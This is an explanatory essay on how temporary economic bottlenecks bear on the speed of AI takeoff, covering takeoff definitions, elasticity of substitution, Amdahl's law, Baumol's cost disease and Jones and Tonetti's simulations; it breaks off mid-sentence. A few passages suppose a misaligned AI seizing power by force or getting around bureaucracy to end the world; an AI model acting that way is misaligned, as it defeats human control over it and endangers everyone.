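# Temporary economic bottlenecks and the speed of AI takeoff

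## What takeoff and bottlenecks are, and what the dispute is about

In discussions of artificial intelligence, *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to transforming it. Forecasts of its length range from weeks to decades, and some forecasters expect no takeoff at all, just one more useful technology. Much of the disagreement concerns bottlenecks. An AI system may design a drug in an afternoon, but patients will still wait years for the clinical trial. If enough of the economy works like that, abundant machine intelligence could change the world rather slowly. Many who expect a fast takeoff accept that such delays exist but argue that they are temporary.

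The word "takeoff" has never had one agreed meaning. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. According to the research group AI Impacts, he called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, calls both the start and the end of this transition "very slippery" and prefers to measure takeoff by AI's effects on the outside world.

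### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes two kinds of takeoff. *Capability takeoff* is how quickly AI systems improve as they collectively approach and pass human intelligence. *Impact takeoff* is how quickly their effect on the world grows from significant to transformative. Davidson counts AI's economic impact as significant once it adds about $5 trillion a year to world output, and as transformative once it causes a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, for instance by making the economy grow about ten times faster.

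Fast capability takeoff makes fast impact takeoff more likely, but the two can differ in speed. Davidson imagines AI abilities rising rapidly while regulation, safety worries and other bottlenecks keep advanced systems out of the economy. If those bottlenecks ease only "gradually over many decades", he writes, impact takeoff could still be slow. Impact can also outpace capability if firms adopt more capable systems with less delay than they adopted the crude ones, because the effects then arrive closer together. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation holds the economic effect near zero until a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of its makers, suddenly takes power by force.

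Davidson trusts his framework more for forecasting AI's capability than its impact, because more factors affect impact. His main forecast is how long AI will take to go from a level that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to one that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. His median is three years in the summary published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, with a 10 per cent chance of less than about four months and a 10 per cent chance of more than twenty years.

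Those guesses are more than three years old, but the definition has held up better. The word "readily" in it means that a task counts only if firms would find it profitable to make the necessary adjustments and could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. A task that AI could do only after five years of rebuilding the workflow around it does not count yet. The capability measure therefore already includes some of the delay that people attribute to the outside world.

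### Measuring the speed by output

The usual test for impact takeoff comes from Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before any two-year doubling. Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that before anyone builds very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version that already speeds up growth a great deal.

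A doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a doubling in one year means 100 per cent. World output now grows at roughly 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 24 years. A "slow" takeoff on this test is therefore very fast by any ordinary standard, and readers new to the term tend to picture something much slower than Christiano meant.

Davidson expresses the test as the ratio of each doubling time to the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. For comparison, he calculates historical ratios from David Roodman's data set, part of which is shown below.

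| Period | Doubling time of world output (years) | Previous doubling time divided by this one |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 to 1500 | 539 | 2.0 |
| 1500 to 1820 | 223 | 2.4 |
| 1820 to 1870 | 83 | 2.7 |
| 1870 to 1913 | 33 | 2.5 |
| 1913 to 1940 | 31 | 1.1 |

Since 1940 the doubling time has varied between 15 and 26 years. On these figures, the Industrial Revolution never reached a ratio of 3 and would count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test. AI Impacts searched the whole record for cases in which output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found them only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, probably, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Davidson's best guess for AI is a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by several slightly below 2, but he gives more than a 20% chance to a ratio above 8, which would be larger than any in his table.

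The test can classify a takeoff as fast even when AI progresses gradually, as the essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. A small sector barely affects total output until it is nearly as large as everything else, so its steady growth can still raise the total suddenly. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes up 1 per cent of output and grows fivefold every year, while the rest grows at 3 per cent a year. If output starts at 100, it reaches 107 after one year, 130 after two, 233 after three and 736 after four. The first one-year doubling begins early in the third year, when output has risen by only about half over the previous four years. The test therefore classifies this takeoff as fast, although the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout.

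Real gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, may also be an unreliable measure of takeoff. The economist Phil Trammell says in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that real GDP "is not a quantity". Statisticians construct it from changing prices and a changing list of goods, and it is least reliable when many of those goods are new, as they would be during an AI takeoff.

### A house designed in a minute

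A *bottleneck* is an input or task whose scarcity limits total output, so that more of everything else adds little. Suppose an architect needs two months to design a house and a crew needs ten months to build it. If an AI system cuts the design time to a minute, the house is ready in about ten months instead of twelve. A second system, a thousand times faster than the first, would save less than a minute more. The finish date now depends on construction, including how soon the concrete hardens, whether the timber has arrived, and when the electrician can come.

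*Cognitive labour* is work that a brain does or that somebody could do remotely, such as architecture. It includes more than office jobs. Davidson gives the example of a plumber, who looks and listens to understand the problem, chooses a plan and decides second by second what to do next. An AI could in principle do all of that, but it could not supply the pipe. Davidson uses house-building to explain why output may lag far behind AI abilities, since some physical inputs are essential and no amount of thinking can replace them. He thinks that going from 100 billion human-level AIs to a trillion might raise GDP by much less than a factor of two.

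Another bottleneck is *schlep*, the tedious work of making a technology function in a real setting. It includes installing, adapting, testing and repairing the technology, training people to use it, and reorganising work around it. For example, the AI's drawings have to open in the planning office's software, and the crew has to learn to read them. If someone finds a sewer where the plans show bare ground, the plans have to be revised, and the insurer may want a human to sign the revision. None of this is intellectually hard, and much of it is waiting for other people.

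### The argument from temporariness

Each of these obstacles could be removed. A factory can make wall panels indoors, a robot can learn wiring, and a council can change its rules. The same seems true of bottlenecks in the wider economy. This suggests the argument that bottlenecks do not prevent a fast takeoff, because none is permanent and advanced AI will remove them.

In *The Great Inflection*, a debate from June 2023, the economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu consider whether AI able to do most or all of the tasks that people do would raise growth to at least ten times the past century's annual rate and keep it there for a decade. Besiroglu gives this a 65 per cent chance, and Clancy 10 to 20 per cent. Besiroglu grants that if AI substitutes poorly for human labour, the slowest tasks will limit growth, but he thinks this means "delaying rather than blocking explosive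 growth". He argues that scarce tasks become expensive, so investors try to automate them, and that once the last ones are automated, the productivity gains they were holding back arrive suddenly.

The claim that bottlenecks are temporary is a strong reason to expect delay rather than permanent stagnation. But it is an incomplete reason to expect a fast takeoff, because a bottleneck that lasts forty years is also temporary. The argument also needs the premise that AI will remove the bottlenecks that matter within whatever span counts as fast, and AI probably has to remove nearly all of them. Even Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century*, part of a series that argues for an enormous impact from AI, accepts that a small gap in what AI can automate could shrink the impact a lot. Even if every bottleneck ends, there may never be a time without any, since new ones can appear as fast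 as the old ones go.

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", including robots, raw materials, training data, crops that take a season to grow, licences, and audiences who want a human performer. He thinks no single one would stop explosive growth, but he worries about their accumulation. People may clear them steadily but more slowly than the optimists expect, or solutions to old problems may create new ones. The economist Tyler Cowen adds, in *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, that human bottlenecks matter more as AI gets more productive. For example, ten times as many good drug ideas would still have to pass through the same regulator.

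More recent exchanges are more openly about dates, and neither side's argument requires any bottleneck to be permanent. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth speeds up only after automation has reached the vast majority of an economy's weak links, the scarce tasks that limit total output, "which delays the large gains". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, highlights two figures from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026): output 4 per cent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor attributes almost all of this gap to different assumptions about when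 robots will be able to do general labour as well as a typical person, expecting this around 2030 and reading Jones as implying the 2040s or later.

Sceptics also need a premise about how long a bottleneck will last. Naming a sector that AI will help only a little is not enough. Carl Shulman, a researcher interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, asks them to show that the lagging sector would hold growth below the explosive threshold. *Foom and Doom 1* makes a similar argument about progress in AI itself. Anyone who expects a smooth takeoff must identify a bottleneck that is correspondingly slow to remove, and cannot say of every ingredient in turn that something else will be the limit.

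Sceptics would say that takeoff is slow if some bottleneck lasts for decades, but that depends on how takeoff is measured. Impact takeoff is slow if many obstacles give way gradually, year by year. If one large obstacle holds for thirty years and then gives way in a single year, output jumps, and takeoff is late and fast by Christiano's test. For capability takeoff, a delay in putting AI to use may be very weak evidence of speed.

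Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the fast view, makes a forecast in which the measures diverge widely. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he agrees that bottlenecks constrain the economy. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait is "bureaucratic time rather than technology time". So he expects world output to stay close to its trend until an AI is powerful enough to get around the bureaucracy, and then he expects the world to end abruptly. This forecast is extreme, but it is consistent to expect both strong bottlenecks and a sudden takeoff.

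The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes a more general objection to GDP. He argues that people preparing for advanced AI need to know when they will lose most of their ability to reduce the risks, which he calls the point of no return. It could come years before growth picks up, because seizing political or military power may take less time than building factories and selling their products. European powers, for example, did most of their conquering before world output began to accelerate. Davidson cites this critique and concedes that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities. The objection seems right for people worried about loss of control. It is much weaker for people who want to know when houses or medicines will become cheap, because output is close to what they care about. Cotra's essay in Planned Obsolescence offers a measure somewhere between these two concerns.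 It counts how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year.

Calling a bottleneck temporary leaves open how long it will last, what will remove it, and whether the bottlenecks that matter will give way together or one at a time. In housebuilding, for example, abundant cognitive labour might speed up the invention of a wall that needs no wet concrete, while getting planning approval and training crews are schlep, meaning tedious but necessary work. It also matters whether AI only replaces the architect or changes how people build houses. Even AI that changes how people build houses might be unable to produce the chips, power and machines that its own growth requires.

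## Why one slow task can hold back a whole economy

In the house-building example, an instant design saves only two months out of twelve. A whole economy can adjust more than one building site can. If design becomes nearly free while construction stays expensive, people can buy fewer new houses and more things that need a lot of design but little work on site. Builders can also use elaborate plans that reduce the amount of bricklaying. How much this helps depends on how easily plentiful things can replace scarce ones.

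Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma). Suppose the price of building work rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of design. If firms respond by using 1 per cent less building work for each unit of design, σ is 1. If they use only half a per cent less, σ is 0.5. If σ is zero, the ratio of building work to design stays fixed, like one left shoe for every right shoe.

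A *production function* is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Jones and Tonetti use a common one, in which σ stays the same however much of each input there is. With just two tasks, design (D) and building (B), their function can take this form:

1/Yʳ = a/Dʳ + b/Bʳ, where r = (1 − σ)/σ

Y is output, and a and b are fixed weights for the importance of each task. If σ is below 1, r is positive. As D grows, the first term then shrinks towards zero while the second stays the same, so output approaches a cap that depends only on B. If B falls to zero, the second term becomes infinite and output falls to zero, however much design there is. In that sense, every task is essential. If σ is above 1, r is negative, and more design can raise output without limit. If σ is exactly 1, the formula instead multiplies the inputs together, and output again has no cap.

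The table shows how many times larger output becomes if the two tasks matter equally and one of them expands while the other stays the same.

| σ | One task grows 10-fold | 100-fold | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | No cap |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.3 | No cap |

When σ is 0.5, the first tenfold increase provides most of the possible gain, so an AI system that is already ten times better than people at design would add little more by becoming a million times better.

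Jones and Tonetti's weak links are tasks of this kind. Within a single task, though, a machine in their model can replace a person completely. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, and in the model these are all ways of doing the same task. But the economy cannot make up for skipping the tilling with better bookkeeping. In an example Jones gives from research, computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

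### Amdahl's law and Baumol's cost disease

Computer engineers know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who set out the argument in 1967. If one step takes up a share s of a program's running time and becomes k times faster, the whole program becomes 1/((1 − s) + s/k) times faster. The architect's two months are a sixth of the building time, so an infinitely fast architect would make the whole project 1/(5/6), or 1.2, times faster, cutting it from twelve months to ten. When σ is 0.5, the production function above becomes the same formula, except that s is a share of income instead of time.

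Baumol's cost disease describes how a slow sector can hold back an economy through wages and prices. The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that playing a string quartet takes as many people and minutes as it ever did, while factory workers produce more every year. Musicians' pay has to keep up with factory pay or they would leave, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people still want both, a growing share of their spending goes to the sector that is not improving, and the whole economy's growth slows towards that sector's rate. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies this to an AI that speeds up the writing of think-pieces in an economy that also has to construct buildings.

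Coey (2025) thinks people conclude too much from Baumol. He imagines an economy where half the workers build houses, half write code, and people want the two goods in equal amounts. As coders become more productive, workers move to construction until almost everyone builds houses. Output of both goods doubles, and then growth stops. If people are a little more willing to substitute one good for the other, the amount of code keeps exploding, but its price falls even faster, and measured growth still goes to zero. Coey argues that such a society could be vastly richer than ours despite zero measured growth. That is possible, but it does not follow from the production function, in which the total gain stays below the cap. He concedes in a note that measured growth does track living standards over time if people divide their spending in the same way however rich they are. His conclusion therefore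 depends on tastes changing with income, or on new and better goods that the statistics miss.

### What infinite software would add

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if some set of tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. The answer depends only on σ and the share s of national income that those tasks earn today.

Let D now stand for all the tasks that AI takes over, and B for everything else. In competitive markets each group earns what its last unit adds to output. With this production function, its share of income then equals its term's share of the right-hand side of the equation. So a/Dʳ makes up a share s of the total 1/Yʳ, and b/Bʳ makes up the other 1 − s. When D grows without limit, a/Dʳ disappears, which leaves:

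1/(new Y)ʳ = (1 − s) / (old Y)ʳ

Since 1/r is σ/(1 − σ), rearranging gives the result:

new Y / old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so s is 0.02. For cognitive labour, Jones and Tonetti start from the roughly two-thirds of GDP that goes to workers and suppose that AI takes over half of it, so s is 1/3. The formula then gives these gains in output:

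| σ | Power σ/(1 − σ) | Unlimited software (s = 2%) | Unlimited cognitive labour (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 3/7 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, unlimited cognitive labour, which amounts to infinite productivity in a third of the economy, makes output only about 1.19 times as large (they report the gain as 18 per cent). Even if AI took over tasks that earn 95 per cent of income, the formula with the same σ would give an economy only 3.6 times today's size.

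Something can be important even when having more of it adds little to output. At σ = 0.5, unlimited software adds 2 per cent to output, but losing 99 per cent of today's software would cut output by about two-thirds. Jones therefore warns that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because somebody who used a powerful AI to break one link, for instance by hacking the financial system, could do far more damage than that link's share of GDP suggests.

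The calculation for cognitive labour assumes that nothing else changes, so the people whose work AI now does for free, who used to earn a third of national income, stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the labour available for those tasks would double. The gain in output would then rise from 19 to 48 per cent at σ = 0.3, and from 50 to 100 per cent at σ = 0.5. These larger gains depend on years of retraining, because accountants, for example, cannot quickly become competent electricians.

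Davidson reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In the model behind the *Takeoff speeds report*, if physical capital and technology stay fixed while cognitive labour grows without limit, GDP never rises more than about fourfold. Extra cognitive labour raises GDP a lot at first because it earns a large share of income. As it becomes abundant, that share shrinks, until machines and buildings limit production.

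Davidson's fourfold figure is much larger than 19 per cent, partly because his model leaves out physical labour. The AI in his model can do everything that people do, and only equipment is scarce. The Jones and Tonetti formula would also give a factor of four if half of all income went to cognitive labour and σ were two-thirds. The two results therefore differ because of their assumptions about s and σ, but both calculations give a cap.

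### How large σ is

The cap depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti do not measure σ across tasks directly, but start from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. When wages rise, a firm can rely more on the tasks that machines already do, and it can also give machines tasks that people used to do. Estimates of substitution between capital and labour include both responses, while σ covers only the first, so these estimates should be an upper bound on σ. Jones and Tonetti cite a mean of 0.3 from a literature survey by Gechert and colleagues, 0.4 to 0.5 from Young, and 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval.

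This is stronger evidence that σ is below 1 than that it is 0.3. If the right upper bound is 0.7, σ could be 0.6, and unlimited cognitive labour would then raise output by 84 per cent.

Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computing power has become correspondingly cheap. If computers could easily stand in for other inputs, businesses would have bought so many that computers' share of income rose. The share did rise from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. If σ is below 1, the share should fall as computers get cheaper, so the earlier rise doesn't fit. But the fall has lasted longer, and businesses had decades to reorganise around computers as it happened.

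Matthew Barnett gets much higher values of σ in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* (2025). He had a language model sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it classed 34 per cent of them as doable from home. He then used data from the pandemic to estimate how well remote work replaces in-person work. About a third of American workers went remote in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9 per cent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may have come from people leaving work entirely. Fitting the production function to these data gave him a σ of 12.9, though he warns readers not to take the number itself seriously. He also looked at how well workers with and without a college education replace each other. Most published estimates lie between 1 and 3, and correcting for journals' tendency to publish low figures suggests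 about 4.

Barnett then calculated what would happen if AI multiplied the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000 and half of the displaced people moved to in-person jobs. With σ at 10, GDP grows more than tenfold, which he considers the more likely outcome. With σ at 0.5, which he calls a pessimistic lower bound, GDP doubles.

The pandemic is weak evidence for such a high σ. An accountant who worked from her kitchen in 2020 was still doing accountancy, so her move shows that accountancy did not need an office, but it is little evidence of whether more accountancy could replace nursing or bricklaying. The tasks that went remote were presumably the easiest to move, and government spending held up GDP in the meantime. Barnett acknowledges that perhaps many more tasks could always have been done remotely, but replies that AI could then take over more of the economy, so the gain would be large anyway.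 That reply has some force because a larger s raises the cap, but the cap remains if σ is below 1.

Critics have also attacked Barnett's lower bound of 0.5, which he takes from the substitution between food and other goods on the grounds that few things are harder to replace than food. But the figure comes from research on inflation policy in poor countries, where it seems to have been an informed guess, and it describes consumers' choices rather than production. Studies of what American industries buy from one another find elasticities much closer to zero.

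The result depends heavily on the choice of σ. Barnett's doubling of output roughly matches the formula above. At σ = 0.5, unlimited remote work multiplies output by 1.5, and displaced workers who move to in-person work enlarge that workforce by a quarter, for a combined factor of about 1.9. At σ = 0.3, the same calculation gives only 1.5, which would still be an enormous gain but far less than a tenfold increase.

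Any measured σ may also be a poor guide to a change this large, because σ need not stay the same as inputs grow. Suppose an accountancy job takes three hours of remote work and one hour in person, a bricklaying job takes one hour of remote work and three in person, and customers value the two jobs equally (an unrealistic assumption that simplifies the arithmetic). With 40 remote hours and 80 in-person hours, the economy can complete 30 jobs, 5 of them accountancy. Eight more remote hours allow 32 jobs, 8 of them accountancy, with no extra in-person hours. An economist who measured σ at this point would conclude that remote work was a perfect substitute for in-person work. But once there are 240 remote hours, every in-person hour goes into accountancy, and the economy completes 80 jobs, a total that more remote hours cannot increase.

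### A few years and a few decades

In that example, a σ measured on small changes overstates what is possible. A σ measured over a short time can understate it. For a year or two a firm has to work with the machines, buildings and staff it already has, so it can do little when one input becomes expensive. Over twenty years it can replace all of these, and somebody may invent a way around the scarce task.

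Coey points out that recorded music is a good substitute for a live string quartet, Baumol's own example of a job that cannot improve. Baumol acknowledged in 1967 that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance. In his 2026 essay, Coey makes a related complaint about the Jones and Tonetti model, in which new ideas raise productivity across all tasks according to a fixed pattern. He argues that real inventors would concentrate on the scarce tasks because they could make more money there.

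Part of this disagreement is about how to describe the same change. One can say that the gramophone raised the elasticity of substitution (σ) between musicians and machines, or that σ was always low and the gramophone was a new procedure for the task of providing music. Jones and Tonetti would choose the second description. Under either description, the scarcity of musicians stopped mattering much to most listeners. Neither gives a reason to expect the next such invention within five years, but anyone who uses a σ estimated from a few years of data to cap output in 2060 is assuming that nobody finds a way around the scarce tasks before then.

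### Bottleneck work and accessory work

The production function treats every task as essential, which seems too strong. An economy could presumably grow a great deal without more wedding singers. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) divides work into two kinds. Work is a *bottleneck* if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it. Work is *accessory* if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded.

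His candidates for bottleneck work include growing food, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. He lists crafts, fine dining, judicial work and academic economics as possible accessory jobs. He adds that which jobs belong in each group depends on what people in the future want and how they produce it.

The test is to imagine an economy a thousand times larger than today's with the same number of people in a given job, and ask what happens to the price of their work. Electricians look like a bottleneck. A thousand times as many factories and power stations would need wiring, and their owners would bid up electricians' pay until machines took over the work. But the answer depends on how narrowly the job is defined. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may still rewire renovated buildings decades from now. That narrower job could be accessory, if people who can't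 find an electrician for an old house can move to a new, factory-wired one.

A violinist in a string quartet is harder to classify. Factories can run without violinists. But if rich audiences keep spending a constant share of their income on live concerts, her fees rise without limit as the economy grows, and her work is a bottleneck under the definition. If most of them are content with recordings, her work is accessory. The definition therefore covers both work that can delay production and work that rich people merely compete to buy, and only a shortage of the first kind would slow the building of power stations.

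Restrepo's suggestion that judges' work is accessory seems doubtful. More trade means more contracts and disputes, and a company may be unable to open a plant until a court has ruled. If the number of judges stayed fixed, the queue for rulings would grow, and reaching the front of it would become more valuable. Judges' work would become accessory only if companies found an equally trusted way to settle disputes.

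The Jones and Tonetti formula omits accessory work, so it sets the cap too low if much of the work that AI leaves to people is accessory. When σ is below 1, fixing the amount of any one task stops growth. If σ is higher but finite, the price of the fixed task rises without limit as output grows, so the task is still a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition.

Restrepo proves that all bottleneck work is eventually automated, and that output then grows as fast as computing power. If AI kept producing more of some bottleneck work while people supplied a fixed amount of another kind, the work done by people would become relatively scarce, and moving computing power to it would eventually be worthwhile. Fortune (2026) reports that his research implies most human work will escape automation because it is not important enough to automate. The 2025 draft proves only that some accessory work *may* remain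 with people.

The proof assumes that AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. For physical work, Restrepo counts energy as part of computing power and assumes that AI can control the necessary machines. Someone who worries that chips, electricity or robots will be scarce is questioning these assumptions, so the theorem shouldn't reassure them. The proof also doesn't establish when its conclusion would take effect.

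The Jones and Tonetti formula contains today's income shares and an elasticity, σ, but nothing about how fast anyone can automate the remaining tasks. With cognitive labour at a third of income and σ at 0.3, it gives the same 19 per cent gain in output whether robots take over the remaining work in eighteen months or in fifty years. Jones and Tonetti have to run a separate simulation to put dates on the gains. Davidson's fourfold cap lasts only as long as the stock of machines and the state of technology stay the same. If the output of all the scarce tasks doubles, the cap doubles too. Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That overstates the point, since a shortage of electricity can cap output just as a shortage of electricians can, but people can build power stations faster than they can raise and train a new generation of workers.

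## How long a bottleneck lasts and how suddenly it ends

Calling a bottleneck "temporary" leaves open both how long it holds and how long it takes to disappear once it starts to ease. The first determines how late a takeoff comes, and the second determines how abrupt it is. A shortage of electricians, for example, could last forty years and then end in two, or it could start easing next year and take forty years to disappear.

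### A long wait or a long removal

Take two equally important tasks, A and B, with σ at 1/2. Output Y then follows from

1/Y = 0.5/A + 0.5/B

If both tasks start at 1, output is also 1. AI then makes A a hundred times as plentiful while B stays the same. Output rises to 1.98, just below its cap of 2. When B later rises tenfold, output rises to 18.2, about nine times its previous level.

The table shows that last step at four different speeds, leaving out all other growth.

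| Time B takes to rise tenfold | Average growth of output per year | Time for output to double | Christiano's doubling test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 818% | 4 months | Fast takeoff |
| 3 years | 109% | 11 months | Fast takeoff, just |
| 10 years | 25% | 3.1 years | Slow takeoff |
| 30 years | 7.7% | 9.4 years | Neither |

In the thirty-year case, output still ends up nine times larger, and growth of 7.7 per cent a year would be remarkable by historical standards. But output never doubles within four years, so by this test there is no takeoff. In this example, B has to rise tenfold within about thirteen years for output to double in four years, and within about three years for output to double in one. None of these figures depends on how long B was stuck beforehand.

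Most of the ninefold jump is output that A could already have supported. If B had risen tenfold first, while A was still at 1, output would have grown by only 82 per cent. Besiroglu expects this backlog of output to arrive suddenly when the last scarce tasks stop being scarce. But however plentiful A becomes during the wait, a tenfold rise in B cannot raise output more than tenfold. And although an engineer might discover overnight a better way to wire houses, nobody can do ten times as much wiring until someone has built the machines or trained the people.

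### Bottlenecks together or in sequence

Removing five bottlenecks that each take three years takes three years in total if people work on them all at once, but fifteen if each one appears only after the previous one is gone.

Some bottlenecks come in sequence because nobody can see the next one yet. Engineers cannot find out how robots wear out in damp basements until robots are working there. Prices can also cause a sequence, because there may be little money in solving the second problem until somebody has solved the first. Suppose three equally important tasks stand at 1, 10 and 100, again with σ at 1/2. The scarcest earns 90 per cent of all income and the second 9 per cent. Once the first has risen to 100, the second earns 83 per cent. Jones makes the general point that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. Investors with foresight could start on the second task early,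 and cheap AI analysts would presumably help them spot it, but they would have to pay for years of work before it earned much.

The order matters for growth as well as for the date. Suppose all five bottlenecks are scarce tasks from the beginning, equally important, and each rises tenfold during the three years that people spend on it. If people deal with them one after another, output goes like this:

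| Bottlenecks removed | Year | Output | Average growth over the previous three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 3 | 1.22 | 7% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.56 | 9% |
| 3 | 9 | 2.17 | 12% |
| 4 | 12 | 3.57 | 18% |
| 5 | 15 | 10.00 | 41% |

Over 70 per cent of the total gain comes in the last three years. Even so, this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because output doubles between years nine and thirteen and never doubles within a single year. If people did the same amount of work on each of the five bottlenecks but removed them all together, output would grow by 115 per cent a year for three years, and takeoff would be fast.

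### What Jones and Tonetti simulate

Jones and Tonetti's simulations have a similar shape, with many more tasks. In their model, a firm hands a task to machines as soon as machines can do it more cheaply than people. New ideas improve machines faster than they improve people. Automation raises output, and because a fixed share of output pays for research, higher output leads to more research. The resulting ideas let machines take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel.

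Jones and Tonetti consider three long-run cases. In the first, people always do some tasks. Their candidates include running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Growth then eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 per cent a year. In the second, machines take over every task by some date, after which they make everything, including more machines, and growth explodes. In the third, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and growth may or may not explode, depending on how strong the flywheel is.

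The model's starting speed is based on how quickly machines took over tasks in the past. This estimate comes from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which was used to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate which of them machines were doing in each decade. For American private business, it put the automated share at 33 per cent in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, the human share halves every forty years and would take about 170 years to fall from 19 per cent to 1 per cent. The simulations start at this pace, which then rises.

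Jones and Tonetti run the model once using the history of the whole private business sector and once assuming that every industry behaves like the computer industry.

| | Private business | Everything like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
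| Outcome around 2060 | Income 13% above the old trend | Infinite income, unless some tasks always need people |

No economy can have infinite income, so the equations stop describing a real economy at about that date. Physical limits that the model leaves out would have constrained growth earlier. The simulation is also hypothetical from its first year, because its growth starts at 4.2 per cent, when the actual trend was about 2 per cent.

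Even this explosion is not especially sudden. Growth rates of 6 per cent in 2030, nearly 10 per cent in 2040 and infinity shortly before 2060 roughly fit a curve on which each doubling of income takes two-thirds as long as the one before. Income would complete a four-year doubling by about 2050 and a one-year doubling about five years later, which makes this a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. The ratio of 1.5 between successive doubling times is also slow on Davidson's scale.

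Growth cannot match the pace at which machines improve while people still do tasks that the rest of production depends on, so the explosion has to wait until the last of these weak links is automated. Machines' faster improvement adds to growth only in proportion to the share of income that machines earn, which in private business was 42 per cent in 2023. That share shrinks unless machines keep moving into new tasks, as computers' share did after the dot-com boom. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had stayed confined to the tasks they did in 1950, American private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth from then until 2023. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss is at least 57 per cent.

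### The "75-year delay"

Jones and Tonetti presented the paper in February 2026 at Markus' Academy, a Princeton seminar series. Summarizing their talk in *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde writes that AI may deliver explosive growth "but with a 75-year delay due to the ...", and that humanity may therefore have time to deal with inequality and AI's existential risks.

In an earlier version of the paper, which matches the figures in the summary, Jones and Tonetti write that the three long-run cases are "indistinguishable for the next 75 years". That is how long it would take before anyone could tell the cases apart by looking at growth, not how long until an explosion. Growth in that version is still only about 4 per cent a year in 2100. In the summary, income becomes infinite in about two centuries in the case where machines take over everything.

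If the model is right, someone who saw unremarkable growth in the 2050 statistics could not tell whether the economy was heading for explosive growth or would be held back permanently by weak links.

The results also depend heavily on the calibration. The outcome in the in-between case depends on a number Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi). If output is permanently 1 per cent higher, research spending is also 1 per cent higher, and the extra ideas eventually raise income per person by Φ per cent. If Φ is below 1, each round of feedback is weaker than the last and growth settles to a steady rate. If Φ is above 1, each round is stronger and growth explodes.

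In the earlier version σ was 0.5 and Φ came out at 1.40, so growth exploded. In the March 2026 version σ is 0.3, machines have a smaller lead over people, and Φ is 0.95. Growth then no longer explodes but creeps towards a long-run rate given by

long-run growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. With n at 1 per cent a year this gives 19 per cent. If Φ were 0.90 it would give 9 per cent, and with a constant population it would give zero.

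Jones and Tonetti also offer an approximation that links Φ to the data. It divides the yearly gain from people's own improvement and from automation by the economy's initial growth rate:

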